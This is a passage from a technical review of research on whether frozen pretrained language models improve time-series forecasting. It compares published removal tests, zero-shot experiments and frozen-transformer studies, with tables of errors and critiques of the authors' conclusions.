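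The comparison between the two frozen versions is cleaner. Frozen pretrained weights beat frozen random weights in 14 of 16 cases. The margins in mean squared error ranged from 0.1% to 3%, and on influenza the random weights were 1.6% better. Pretraining therefore has a small but fairly consistent advantage, which the count of overall winners does not show.

### Shuffled inputs

A common argument for language models is that they learn to handle ordered sequences from text and can apply this skill to numbers. Tan and colleagues tested this by shuffling the values in the look-back window. If the system depends on the language model to process the order of the values, shuffling should raise the error much more with the language model than without it. The table shows the increase in error after a complete shuffle.

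| System | ETTh1, with | Without | Electricity, with | Without | Influenza, with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 52% | 56% | 212% | 221% | 99% | 77% |
| CALF | 51% | 56% | 235% | 240% | 113% | 118% |
| One Fits All | 62% | 59% | 238% | 250% | 86% | 69% |

Every version depends heavily on the order of the input, but the language model adds little to that dependence. Across all eight datasets, shuffling the input reduced accuracy more with the language model than without it in only 9 of 24 cases.

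The parts that remain after the language model is removed can explain the result. The encoder has a separate weight for each time step within a patch, and Time-LLM's head has separate weights for each patch, so both are sensitive to order on their own. CALF's language model receives each variable's whole window as one position, so the shuffling test cannot show whether it could read the order of the time steps.

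A forecaster's sensitivity to order therefore doesn't show whether its language model uses order, because the head could be using it, either alone or together with the language model. A system whose head receives only the output at the last position would allow a sharper test, since only the language model could pass information about the order of earlier patches to that head.

### A tenth of the training data

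If what a language model learned from text makes up for scarce data, removing the model should reduce accuracy most when the training set is small. Tan and colleagues trained versions of *Time-LLM* and CALF on 10% of the data from seven datasets.

For *Time-LLM* the result was nearly a draw. Tan and colleagues report eight wins each for the full system and the version without a language model, but the errors they list give seven wins, six losses and a tie. The size of the differences slightly favors the language model. Removing it raised the mean squared error by 12% on ETTh1 and 10% on ETTh2, and lowered it by only 3% on ETTm1 and ETTm2. But the full system's errors come from its original paper and were consistently lower than those in the reruns, so this comparison probably overstates the language model's benefit.

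CALF was more accurate without its language model in 12 of 14 cases. Most of the differences were below 2%, but removing the model cut the mean squared error by 9% on Traffic and 7% on Electricity. Even a tenth of those datasets contains hundreds of series, so the test does not cover forecasting with only a few weeks of data from one source.

### Linear layers, random weights and other tasks

Zheng and colleagues extended the comparison to a fourth system, S2IP, and three more tasks: imputation (filling in missing values), anomaly detection and classification. S2IP splits a series into trend, seasonal and remaining parts and puts related word prototypes in front of them. The researchers also added a version that replaces the language model with one linear layer and a normalization layer.

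In forecasting, the linear layer had a lower mean squared error than the language model in 23 of 32 combinations of system and dataset, and a higher one in seven. Random weights had a lower error than pretrained weights in 16 combinations and a higher one in 15. Removing the backbone altogether lowered the error in 15 and raised it in 16. Zheng and colleagues write that random weights outperform *Time-LLM*'s pretrained ones on every dataset, but their results show this on only five of eight.

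The next table shows *One Fits All*'s average performance on each task across datasets. The forecasting average leaves out the influenza dataset because its much larger errors would dominate the result. F1 is a score out of 100 that rises as more anomalies are found and falls with false alarms.

| Task and measure | Language model | Random weights | Linear layer | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, MSE | 0.320 | 0.345 | 0.320 | 0.321 |
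| Imputation, MSE | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.073 | 0.075 |
| Anomaly detection, F1 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| Classification, accuracy | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Imputation is the clear exception. Removing the backbone from *One Fits All* raised the error by more than half on average and tripled it on ETTm1, from 0.027 to 0.083. A backbone with random weights undid most of that increase, with an error of 0.042 on ETTm1. The layers themselves seem to help with this task, and pretraining may add something. In *Time-LLM*, however, random weights beat pretrained ones on all six imputation datasets. Zheng and colleagues had to adapt *Time-LLM* to imputation themselves, while *One Fits All* was built to handle it.

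In anomaly detection, the language model was best in only 3 of 20 combinations, compared with 5 each for the linear layer and random weights. However, it had the highest average F1 in *One Fits All* and *Time-LLM*, although it led random weights by less than half a point. In classification, the six versions of *One Fits All*, CALF and S2IP were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

In the forecasting row, *One Fits All* did worse with random weights than with pretrained ones, but it did as well with no backbone as with the pretrained one. Frozen random layers can scramble the input, so outperforming them doesn't prove that a pretrained backbone adds anything.

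Zheng and colleagues also argue that language models capture less of the structure of a series over time. They measure this with the Durbin–Watson statistic, $D$, which is the sum of the squared changes from one forecast error to the next, divided by the sum of the squared errors. $D$ is about 2 if successive errors are unrelated and near 0 if each error closely resembles the one before it. For *One Fits All* on ETTh1, $D$ was 0.321 with the language model, 0.338 with the linear layer and 0.333 with neither. The correlation between neighboring errors is roughly $1-D/2$, so these values correspond to correlations of 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83, a negligible difference. High correlation is also normal in long forecasts, because a forecast that starts too high tends to stay too high for many steps.

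### What equal accuracy means

A removal test retrains the encoder and head, whose weights are $\theta$, for each backbone $B$. It therefore compares the lowest errors that training can reach:

$$\Delta = \min_{\theta} E(\theta,\text{no backbone}) - \min_{\theta} E(\theta,B)$$

A $\Delta$ of zero means that the trained parts can do as well without the backbone. The backbone may contain nothing useful, or it may contain something that the trained parts can learn from the same data.

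If a language model has learned from text to continue repeating patterns, and this skill also works on patches, it could predict Tuesday's load in the utility's system by continuing the daily cycle. But a linear head trained on thousands of windows from the same town can learn to copy the value from 24 hours earlier, which gives much the same forecast. In that case, removing the language model would not reduce accuracy. If the utility applied both systems to a series with a different cycle, the head's fixed weights would copy the wrong hour, while the language model might still continue the pattern.

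The benchmark also limits how large $\Delta$ can be. The small gap between DLinear and PatchTST on the ETT datasets suggests that simple models are already close to the best possible forecast. If so, even an excellent backbone can barely improve on them.

Tan and colleagues conclude only that existing methods make little use of a language model's abilities on established forecasting tasks. On their conference poster, they answer the question in their paper's title with "Unfortunately, Not Yet!" They write that language models may still help with tasks that combine time series and text, and they note that they tested only forecasting, and only on evenly spaced series.

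### When the trained parts can do the job alone

Zhang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that these tests can fail to detect a useful backbone. They built three frozen backbones with GPT-2's 12-layer architecture: one with GPT-2's own weights, one with diagonal, near-identity weights, and one with weights trained on a large collection of time series. For each small public dataset, they trained a new encoder and head around each backbone and measured the error on that dataset's test period.

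They report no significant differences between the three backbones. The near-identity backbone did as well as GPT-2, which agrees with the removal tests. But the backbone trained on time series did no better, although it should hold knowledge relevant to forecasting. Because the test did not detect this expected benefit, its results don't rule out a benefit from training on text. The backbones did perform differently when Zhang and colleagues trained the outer parts on a large collection and tested them on unfamiliar datasets.

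In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-2 frozen, trained the encoder and head on one dataset at a time, and tested each system on ETTh1. The mean squared error was 0.362 after training on ETTh1 itself and 0.368 after training on Electricity, which has similar patterns. It rose to 0.714 after training on Weather and 1.079 after training on exchange rates. The encoder and head fit their training data closely, and the frozen GPT-2 could not make up for a poor match. Any forecaster would suffer from unsuitable training data, however, so this doesn't prove that the accuracy comes entirely from the encoder and head.

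Zhang and colleagues found that the errors of *One Fits All* and *Time-LLM* grew relative to PatchTST's as datasets got larger, while those of two other small networks did not. They attribute this to underfitting, since a frozen backbone leaves few weights to train. Tan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On Traffic and Electricity, the two largest shared benchmarks, a trained transformer block beat the language model in all three systems.

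Qiu and colleagues agree that removing the language model has little effect when training data are limited. They attribute the negative findings to small datasets, tests on familiar data and the use of only a language model's early layers. The last explanation fits *One Fits All* and CALF, which use six layers of GPT-2, but not *Time-LLM*, which uses all 32 layers of Llama and gained least from its language model.

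Removal can also hurt on a small dataset if its patterns are hard to learn. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) tests forecasts made from short records of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different outcomes. Its system, which uses pretrained GPT-2 blocks, was generally more accurate than a transformer of the same depth and width that started from random weights. Because the two are the same size, this comparison is a better test of pretraining than replacing a whole language model with one layer. However, larger language models brought no consistent gain, and fine-tuning GPT-2 reduced the long-range errors further.

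## What happens when the trained parts learn from large and varied data?

The frozen language model makes more of a difference when the training data is large and varied, but the two largest studies disagree about how useful it is. *From Text to Time?* (Zhang, Feng and Li, 2025), the first version of the study Zhang and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in 2026, found that a frozen GPT-2 forecasts unfamiliar datasets less accurately than the same network trained on time series. Qiu and colleagues found the reverse, and also found that removing the language model raises the error on most unfamiliar datasets. In both studies, the frozen model did relatively well on series whose behavior drifts over time and relatively badly on large, regular ones such as Electricity.

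### Frozen GPT-2 against the same network trained on time series

An encoder and head trained on one small dataset can fit it without help from the backbone, so Zhang and colleagues trained them on a large mixed collection instead. They then tested the system zero-shot, meaning on datasets absent from training. Each window of 672 values forms seven patches of 96, and the system predicts the next patch. The study compares three versions of this system:

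- The frozen version keeps GPT-2's weights and trains only the encoder and head.
- The retrained version keeps that encoder and head fixed, gives GPT-2's layers random weights and trains those layers.
- The fully trained version starts with random weights everywhere and trains all of them.

All three learned from the same set of about 100 million samples from UTSD, a public archive. The table gives the mean squared error of a 96-step forecast, averaged over five runs. In the last column, a single trained linear layer replaces GPT-2, and the patch vectors have 32 numbers instead of 768. Zhang and colleagues report results for that version on five datasets.

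| Dataset | Frozen GPT-2 | Retrained layers | Fully trained | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.476 | 0.427 | 0.417 | – |
| ETTh2 | 0.273 | 0.291 | 0.269 | 0.271 |
| ETTm1 | 0.542 | 0.419 | 0.434 | – |
| ETTm2 | 0.209 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| Traffic | 0.639 | 0.577 | 0.508 | 0.708 |
| Electricity | 0.263 | 0.232 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Exchange | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.205 |

Frozen GPT-2 had a higher error than the fully trained version on every dataset, by 1% on ETTh2, 14% on ETTh1, 26% on Traffic and 33% on Electricity. Retraining only GPT-2's layers lowered the error on five of the seven datasets, even though the encoder and head had been fitted to the original GPT-2. Timer, which Zhang and colleagues trained on the same samples, beat frozen GPT-2 on six datasets.

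Zhang and colleagues take the near-identity backbone's much higher errors (0.802 on ETTh1 and 1.508 on Traffic) as evidence that the language weights still contribute something, but that backbone probably passed very little information to the head. The linear layer is a more demanding comparison, and it beat frozen GPT-2 on three of five datasets. GPT-2 was 10% better on Traffic and 36% better on Exchange, but repeating the last value gives a lower error on Exchange than any in the table. Traffic is therefore the only dataset on which frozen GPT-2 had a convincing advantage over the linear layer.

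The system makes longer forecasts by feeding its own output back in as input. As forecasts lengthened from 96 to 720 steps, the gap between the frozen and fully trained versions shrank from 25% to 3% on ETTm1 but grew from 14% to 24% on ETTh1.

### Adding a little data from the target series

Zero-shot forecasts are much less accurate than those of a simple model trained on the series itself. The errors of DLinear, one such model, are a little over half those of frozen GPT-2 on Electricity and ETTm1. A utility with some history of its own would therefore want to train a model on it.

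Zhang and colleagues gave each version 10% of the target dataset's training data. Retraining the encoder and head around frozen GPT-2 cut the error from 0.263 to 0.180 on Electricity and from 0.639 to 0.492 on Traffic. These improvements were larger than those of the fully trained version, whose error fell from 0.198 to 0.154 on Electricity and from 0.508 to 0.457 on Traffic. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call GPT-2's improvement limited.

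On ETTm1, the error fell only from 0.542 to 0.512. It fell to 0.428 when Zhang and colleagues instead kept the encoder and head fixed and trained GPT-2's layers. Training GPT-2's layers worked better than training the encoder and head on five of the seven datasets, but with the fully trained version, training the layers was not better on any of them. This supports their view that GPT-2's weights limit the frozen system, and that a backbone trained on time series mainly needs an encoder and head that suit the new dataset.

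### More data or more relevant data

A frozen system gains little from a larger training collection. When Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder and head on a tenth of UTSD's smallest subset, the zero-shot error on ETTh1 was 0.491, and with roughly 20 times as much data it was 0.476. Training only on Electricity, a dataset that resembles ETTh1, gave an error of 0.368, lower than even the fully trained version's error after 100 million mixed samples. For forecasting a single target, a closely related dataset may be more useful than a huge general one.

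Zhang and colleagues explain the small gain with a scaling law, a formula for how error depends on the size of the model and the dataset. Leaving out details, it is

$$L \approx a\,N^{-4/d} + b\,\frac{N}{D} + c$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training samples, and $d$ the number of dimensions in which the series effectively vary. The first term is the error from a model too simple to fit the patterns. The second is the error from fitting noise, which grows with the model and shrinks with more data. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the best model size:

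$$N^{*} \propto D^{\,d/(d+4)}$$

The best model size therefore grows with the dataset, but the trained parts of a frozen system cannot grow to match. This would explain why the errors of *One Fits All* and *Time-LLM* rose relative to PatchTST's on larger datasets. However, this explanation counts a frozen language model as a small model by assuming that its fixed weights add little useful capacity, which is close to what the study was meant to test.

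### How many samples is GPT-2 worth?

To measure GPT-2's contribution, Zhang and colleagues gave the retrained version more and more training samples until its zero-shot error matched that of frozen GPT-2. This generally took 15 to 50 million samples, depending on the dataset. They consider this a small contribution for a language model of GPT-2's size.

The estimate does not show how much data training from scratch would need, because the retrained version uses an encoder and head that had already learned from all 100 million samples. The range also cannot describe ETTh2 and ETTm2 well, because the retrained version still performed worse than frozen GPT-2 on those datasets after the full 100 million.

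The samples also overlap heavily. According to *Learning from Points and Patches* (2026), the UTSD archive has up to one billion time points. If each sample covers 672 input and 96 target points, 100 million samples contain about 77 billion points, so each point in the archive appears in more than 75 samples on average. Even 15 million samples, drawn at random, would contain more than ten times as many points as the archive. The estimate may therefore reflect how long the network has to train more than how much data it needs.

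Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, measured a similar quantity and found that models starting from random weights never matched those starting from language weights. They trained T5, another language model, on a large time-series archive without freezing the backbone. For each level of validation loss, they counted the extra training tokens that the randomly initialized model needed to reach it. That model stopped improving while the one with language weights continued to improve, so no number of extra tokens would have closed the gap. The result held for three ways of encoding numbers and for models of 60, 220 and 770 million parameters.

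Zhang and colleagues found no such gap when they trained GPT-2's layers on their 100 million samples, starting from either pretrained or random weights. The errors differed by about 3% at most, and the random start did better on five of seven datasets. The training settings may explain part of the disagreement. In Riachi and colleagues' experiments, larger models with random weights did worse than smaller ones, which suggests that the larger models had trouble training rather than too little useful data.

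*Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (2025) reports that starting from the language weights of a small Qwen3 model gave similar or lower errors than starting without them at every vocabulary size. Roger and colleagues found that language weights made training several times faster, but that errors were similar with or without them by step 4,096. Language weights clearly speed up learning in several of these experiments, but it is less clear whether any advantage lasts once the whole network has trained on enough series.

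### Training on 55 datasets

Qiu and colleagues trained on 55 datasets, which hold most of their eight billion observations, and kept seven other datasets for zero-shot tests. Each window has 512 values, split into patches of 32, and comes with a text prompt that describes the dataset and gives the window's minimum, maximum and median. Their system with aligned patches keeps GPT-2 frozen, while their other system fine-tunes it.

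The frozen system was retrained with random weights in GPT-2 and again with GPT-2 removed. The table gives the mean squared errors, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. For the familiar datasets, training included an earlier part of the same series. NN contains daily cash demand, AQShunyi contains air quality in Beijing, CzenLan and ZafNoo contain sap flow in plants, and PEMS contains road traffic.

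| Dataset | Familiar | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random weights | GPT-2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Yes | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 |
| ETTh2 | Yes | 0.348 | 0.377 | 0.363 |
| ETTm1 | Yes | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.328 |
| ETTm2 | Yes | 0.252 | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Weather | Yes | 0.225 | 0.244 | 0.240 |
| Traffic | Yes | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Exchange | Yes | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Covid | Yes | 1.383 | 2.135 | 1.539 |
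| Electricity | Yes | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| NN | Yes | 0.804 | 0.821 | 0.828 |
| Wind | No | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| Solar | No | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| AQShunyi | No | 0.612 | 0.679 | 0.638 |
| CzenLan | No | 0.274 | 0.342 | 0.311 |
| ZafNoo | No | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 |
| NASDAQ | No | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| PEMS | No | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.275 |

Pretrained GPT-2 had the lowest error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven unseen ones, by both squared and absolute error. Pretrained weights had lower squared error than random ones on all 17 datasets, but random weights had the lower absolute error on ZafNoo. Random weights had higher absolute error than no language model on every dataset, but slightly lower squared error on NN and PEMS. Qiu and colleagues state that pretrained weights always beat random ones and that random weights always did worse than no language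 model, without noting these exceptions.

Frozen random layers can scramble the input, so removing GPT-2 is a more informative comparison than replacing it with random layers. Removal lowered the error by 2% to 7% on ETTh1, ETTm1, Traffic and Electricity and raised it by 3% to 16% on the other familiar datasets. On the unseen datasets, GPT-2 reduced the average error by 31%, but the reduction falls to 16% without NASDAQ and to 5% without NASDAQ and Wind.

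The NASDAQ result is also the least reliable. The dataset has five variables and 1,244 time steps. A window of 512 steps and a horizon of 720 use 1,232 of those steps, leaving at most 13 starting points for each variable, all within about two weeks. The result also depends on the parts around the language model. Without GPT-2, the error was 1.854 with the frozen system's design and 1.023 with the fine-tuned system's. Qiu and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

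They also trained the second system from random weights, which provides a rough counterpart to Zhang and colleagues' fully trained version. Frozen GPT-2 had a lower squared error than this system on all seven unseen datasets, by 4% to 23%, and on eight of the ten familiar ones. It also beat the published Chronos on all seven unseen datasets and the published Moirai on five. Those models had learned from different data, so the comparison with them is weaker evidence about the language weights.

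Even on datasets seen in training, training on all 55 together lowered the frozen system's squared error in 34 of 40 combinations of dataset and horizon, compared with training on one dataset at a time. The six exceptions were on ETTh1, Traffic and Electricity, where the system also did better without GPT-2.

### Distribution shift as a predictor

Qiu and colleagues found that the language model helps most under distribution shift, meaning a change in a series' statistical behavior over time. Among the ten familiar datasets, they rate ETTh2, ETTm2, Weather, Exchange, Covid and NN as high in shift, and GPT-2 helped on exactly those six. The chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 210 if the six successes had fallen at random among the ten. That figure overstates the evidence, because ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same equipment at different intervals, as do ETTh2 and ETTm2, and because the explanation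 came after the results.

The measure of shift is also flawed because it ignores the size of a change. It sets evenly spaced levels between a series' lowest and highest values and finds the median time at which the series is above each level. It then rescales these median times to run from 0 to 1 and takes their median. Because of the rescaling, a load that rises in a straight line scores 0.5 whether it grows by 1% or triples.

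*CTRL* (2026), in which a language model guides corrections to another model's forecasts, instead measures shift by comparing the means of the training and test data. Its gains also grow with shift, but it treats Weather as the most stationary of its datasets, while Qiu and colleagues rate Weather as high in shift. A developer therefore cannot yet rely on any one shift score to decide whether a language model will help.

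Qiu and colleagues also varied one property at a time in synthetic data, using 100 series of 20,000 values for each property. The advantage of pretrained weights grew as the timing, size and noise of an oscillation changed more strongly over the series. It did not grow when the mean and scale changed over time, which they treat as a separate property, stationarity. This makes sense because normalizing each window already removes most changes in mean and scale. Stronger trends and seasonal cycles also made little difference.

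When the rules for regime transitions, or switches between patterns, became more complicated, a trainable transformer did better than no backbone, even if it started from random weights. The architecture seems to help in that case, with or without language training.

The transition score for real data is harder to interpret. It is computed by sorting values into low, middle and high groups and counting moves between groups. Under this formula, a series that moves at random scores near zero, and one that stays in each group for long stretches scores high. A high score therefore indicates a regular order of groups rather than the frequent and complex changes that Qiu and colleagues associate with it.

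Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Frozen GPT-2 came within 10% of the fully trained version on ETTh2, ETTm2 and Exchange, all of which Qiu and colleagues rate as high in shift. It was 14% to 33% worse on the other four datasets. When Zhang and colleagues added an artificial trend to Electricity, the strongest trend raised frozen GPT-2's error from 0.263 to 0.368 and the fully trained version's from 0.198 to 0.428, so the frozen version had the lower error.

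They attribute this to low capacity, not to anything learned from text. In their account, a system with few trained weights relies on recent values, which suits a series whose older behavior no longer applies. The linear layer's better results than frozen GPT-2 on ETTh2 and ETTm2 fit that account. Qiu and colleagues' removal test fits it less well. Removing GPT-2 from their system also leaves a small network, but that network did worse on the shifting series.

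### Letting each patch skip the language model

To see which inputs make use of the language model, Qiu and colleagues added a router, a small trained module that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. The router gives each path $i$ a score $z_i$, adds random noise $g_i$ and picks the path with the higher total. An abrupt choice like this has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth version of it:

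$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((z_i+g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((z_j+g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

As the temperature $\tau$ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, the smooth version of the choice approaches the abrupt one. A penalty in the training loss also pulls the overall share of patches going through GPT-2 toward 50%, so the shares show relative preferences better than absolute ones.

On familiar data, the router sent 59% to 73% of patches through frozen GPT-2 on the six datasets where the removal test showed that GPT-2 helped, and 14% to 21% on the four where it did not. On unseen data, it sent 65% to 84% of patches through GPT-2 with pretrained weights but only 14% to 26% with random ones. The router had evidently learned to use the pretrained layers because, unlike the random ones, they produced something useful.

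Results on the unseen datasets do not support Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that patches tend to take the path with the lower error. The table lists these datasets by the share of patches that went through GPT-2, along with the change in squared error when GPT-2 was removed.

| Unseen dataset | Share through GPT-2 | Change in error after removal |
|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 65% | +152% |
| Wind | 66% | +43% |
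| Solar | 69% | +26% |
| CzenLan | 71% | +14% |
| PEMS | 75% | +7% |
| ZafNoo | 78% | −6% |
| AQShunyi | 84% | +4% |

The order is nearly the reverse of what their conclusion predicts. The router sent the smallest shares of patches to GPT-2 on the datasets where GPT-2 helped most, and it sent 78% of ZafNoo's patches to GPT-2 even though this made the forecasts worse. The router was never trained on these datasets, so it could not learn which path suits them. It may have learned to send unusual-looking patches to GPT-2. A high share of patches sent to GPT-2 is therefore no evidence that GPT-2 will improve forecasts on a new series.

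### Larger language models

A bigger or newer language model does not reliably forecast better. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen-1.8B and LLaMA3-8B did not consistently outperform the much smaller GPT-2. In Qiu and colleagues' frozen system, Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters had a slightly higher average error than GPT-2 on both familiar datasets (0.477 against 0.471) and unseen ones (0.529 against 0.524).

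Skill with language does not predict the benefit either. Riachi and colleagues found that Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, was a worse starting point than plain T5. For the first six million training tokens, it was worse than random weights.

When Qiu and colleagues kept only the first half of the language model's layers, the error rose on both familiar and unseen data. This fits their explanation for why systems that use only GPT-2's early layers had negative results.

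### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Zhang and colleagues say the language model has limited potential, while Qiu and colleagues say an intact language model is indispensable at scale. Their experiments differ in several ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Same network trained on time series | Same system with GPT-2 randomized or removed |
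| Text prompt | None | Dataset description and window statistics |
| Input to GPT-2 | Plain patches of 96 values | Patches of 32 values, aligned with word embeddings |
| Unseen test data | Seven common benchmarks | Seven less common datasets |
| Horizon in main tests | 96 steps | 96 to 720 steps |
| Runs per result | Five | One |

The disagreement arises partly because the two groups ask different questions. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a frozen GPT-2 can keep up with a network trained on time series, and Qiu and colleagues ask whether their system gets worse without GPT-2. GPT-2 could improve Qiu and colleagues' system and still forecast less accurately than a network trained on time series. Even by their own test, "indispensable" is too strong, because removing GPT-2 lowered the squared error on 5 of 17 datasets.

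The two studies conflict on how frozen GPT-2 compares with a transformer trained from scratch on time series. GPT-2 did worse on all seven unseen datasets in Zhang and colleagues' study but better on all seven in Qiu and colleagues'. The choice of datasets may explain the difference. The two sets of unseen datasets did not overlap, and four of Zhang and colleagues' seven are the low-shift datasets on which Qiu and colleagues' system also did better without GPT-2.

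The prompt may matter as much. Without it, the frozen system's average error on unseen data rose from 0.524 to 0.673, higher than the 0.609 of the transformer that Qiu and colleagues trained from scratch with a prompt. That transformer may also have been poorly tuned, since they list one learning rate for all versions of the forecaster.

In both studies, GPT-2's pretrained weights were useful for forecasting, with lower squared error than uninformative frozen weights on every dataset. The results also agree on Electricity, where a small trained network without a language model beat frozen GPT-2 both when the dataset was familiar and when it was new. A utility with regular hourly load data therefore has reason to try the small network first. The case for a frozen language model is better on an unfamiliar series that keeps changing, although a linear model may do equally well there.

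## Is it the language training that helps, or would any large network do?

Language training usually helps. When researchers freeze a transformer's layers and train the parts around them, weights learned from text nearly always beat random ones. Some of the advantage may come from the scale of the trained weights rather than anything specific to language. A wide random network can also solve certain tasks perfectly. In forecasting, weights learned from text clearly speed up training, but studies disagree about whether they lower the final error.

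### The Frozen Pretrained Transformer

Lu and colleagues kept GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers fixed and trained a linear input layer, a linear output layer, the layer norms and the position vectors. They call the result a Frozen Pretrained Transformer. For photographs, they trained about 107,000 weights, or 0.09% of the model. As in Kumavat and colleagues' simple GPT-2 forecaster, only the frozen attention can combine information from different positions.

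None of their seven tasks is forecasting. Two use bit strings, and the model must recall a partly hidden string in one and compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two strings in the other. ListOps involves evaluating nested list operations, such as taking the maximum of several numbers. MNIST involves classifying handwritten digits. Two tasks involve classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which the model receives in patches in one task and as single gray pixels in the other. The last task is to sort proteins into 1,195 types of fold.

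The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Matched random" weights are random but match the language weights' mean and standard deviation in each layer. The last two columns come from transformers pretrained on the bit-recall task and on images.

| Task | Language | Random | Matched random | Bit strings | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit recall | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
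| ListOps | 38.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 68.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 38.6 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 36.7 | 43.0 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

Language weights beat ordinary random weights on six tasks and tied on XOR, which both solved. Giving the random weights the same mean and standard deviation as the language weights closed at least half of the gap on four of the six tasks, but lowered accuracy on both versions of CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues conclude that a simple change to the initial weights cannot reproduce the benefit of language training. Their conclusion holds for CIFAR-10, but on ListOps and MNIST the change reproduced most of the benefit.

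Pretraining on images gave higher accuracy than pretraining on language on both versions of CIFAR-10, as one would expect. Pretraining on bit strings came close to language on MNIST but was worse than random weights on proteins.

Language weights also shortened training. The frozen model converged 40 times as fast as the random one on XOR and two to four times as fast on four other tasks, though no faster on CIFAR-10 patches or proteins.

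Training the layer norms makes this more than input-output tuning. When Lu and colleagues froze the layer norms too, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 61.5% with language weights and 55.0% with random ones. The gap stayed at 6.5 points. However, the random network with trained layer norms (61.7%) did as well as the pretrained network with frozen ones, so training the layer norms helped about as much as the language training.

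### How the learning rate changes the result

Lu and colleagues also reported that their frozen model roughly matched transformers trained in full. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) traced that result to the learning rate. The original experiments used 0.001 for all but one task, just below the rate at which a fully trained transformer's accuracy collapses.

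Rothermel and colleagues repeated four tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They chose the best rate for each version on separate validation data and averaged three runs. They also fixed the ListOps data, in which truncated sequences and missing closing brackets had made the long problems impossible to solve. The table shows the new test accuracies in percent.

| Task | Frozen, random | Frozen, language | Fully trained, random start | Fully trained, language start |
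|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.9 | 46.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 61.8 | 66.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 44.2 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 67.8 |

With tuned learning rates, full training beat freezing on every task, by 10 to 12 points on ListOps and CIFAR-10 patches. Full training also took fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 patches, full training from language weights needed about 43,000 steps to reach the frozen model's best accuracy, while the frozen model needed 380,000. Even on its training images, the frozen model reached only 68% accuracy, compared with 99% for full training.

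Language weights still beat random ones in all four frozen comparisons, and the frozen random network never reached the frozen pretrained network's accuracy within the 300,000 to 400,000 steps allowed. When Rothermel and colleagues trained every weight, starting from language weights gave a large benefit only on CIFAR-10 pixels.

Tuning changed the size of the frozen model's advantage. On MNIST it shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, because the random network improved from 91.7% to 98.0%. On CIFAR-10 pixels it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore misstate the advantage by several points in either direction. Forecasting studies run the same risk when they test random weights with settings chosen for pretrained ones.

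### How much a random network can do

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) gave two-layer transformers random weights and trained only the token embeddings, the position vectors and the output layer. The tasks were addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and finding a marker in a sequence and returning the value that followed it. The table shows median test accuracy over ten random starts. Width is the number of values in each vector.

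| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random, width 1,024, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Marker lookup | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The wide random network solved all four tasks perfectly, but only when training included the input embeddings. Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. A wide random network transforms vectors in many ways, and training the embeddings places the inputs in a small set of directions where the random layers happen to perform the right calculation. A narrow network has fewer directions to choose from.

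To test the explanation, the researchers trained the embeddings of a random network 512 values wide to imitate other small transformers. It imitated transformers 12 values wide well, but the error rose sharply at widths of 16 and 32. Random layers also stored little information. When memorizing arbitrary number pairs, the random network learned 5% of the examples, while a fully trained one learned 81%. On simple children's stories, a random network 512 values wide predicted the next word only about as well as a fully trained one 32 values wide.

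Some forecasting resembles the marker lookup. A forecaster can continue a daily load cycle by finding the same hour on an earlier day and returning what followed, and in principle a frozen random transformer could do that too. But a linear patch encoder has less freedom than an embedding table, because it must use one matrix for all patches instead of a separate trained vector for each token.

Small forecasting networks can also work with random layers. *Frozen in Time* (2025) reports that on ETTh1, PatchTST with all five transformer layers frozen has a mean squared error within 0.75% of the fully trained version's. But DLinear, which has no transformer layers, matches PatchTST on that dataset at a 96-step horizon, so any layers that let the input through would probably have given a similar result.

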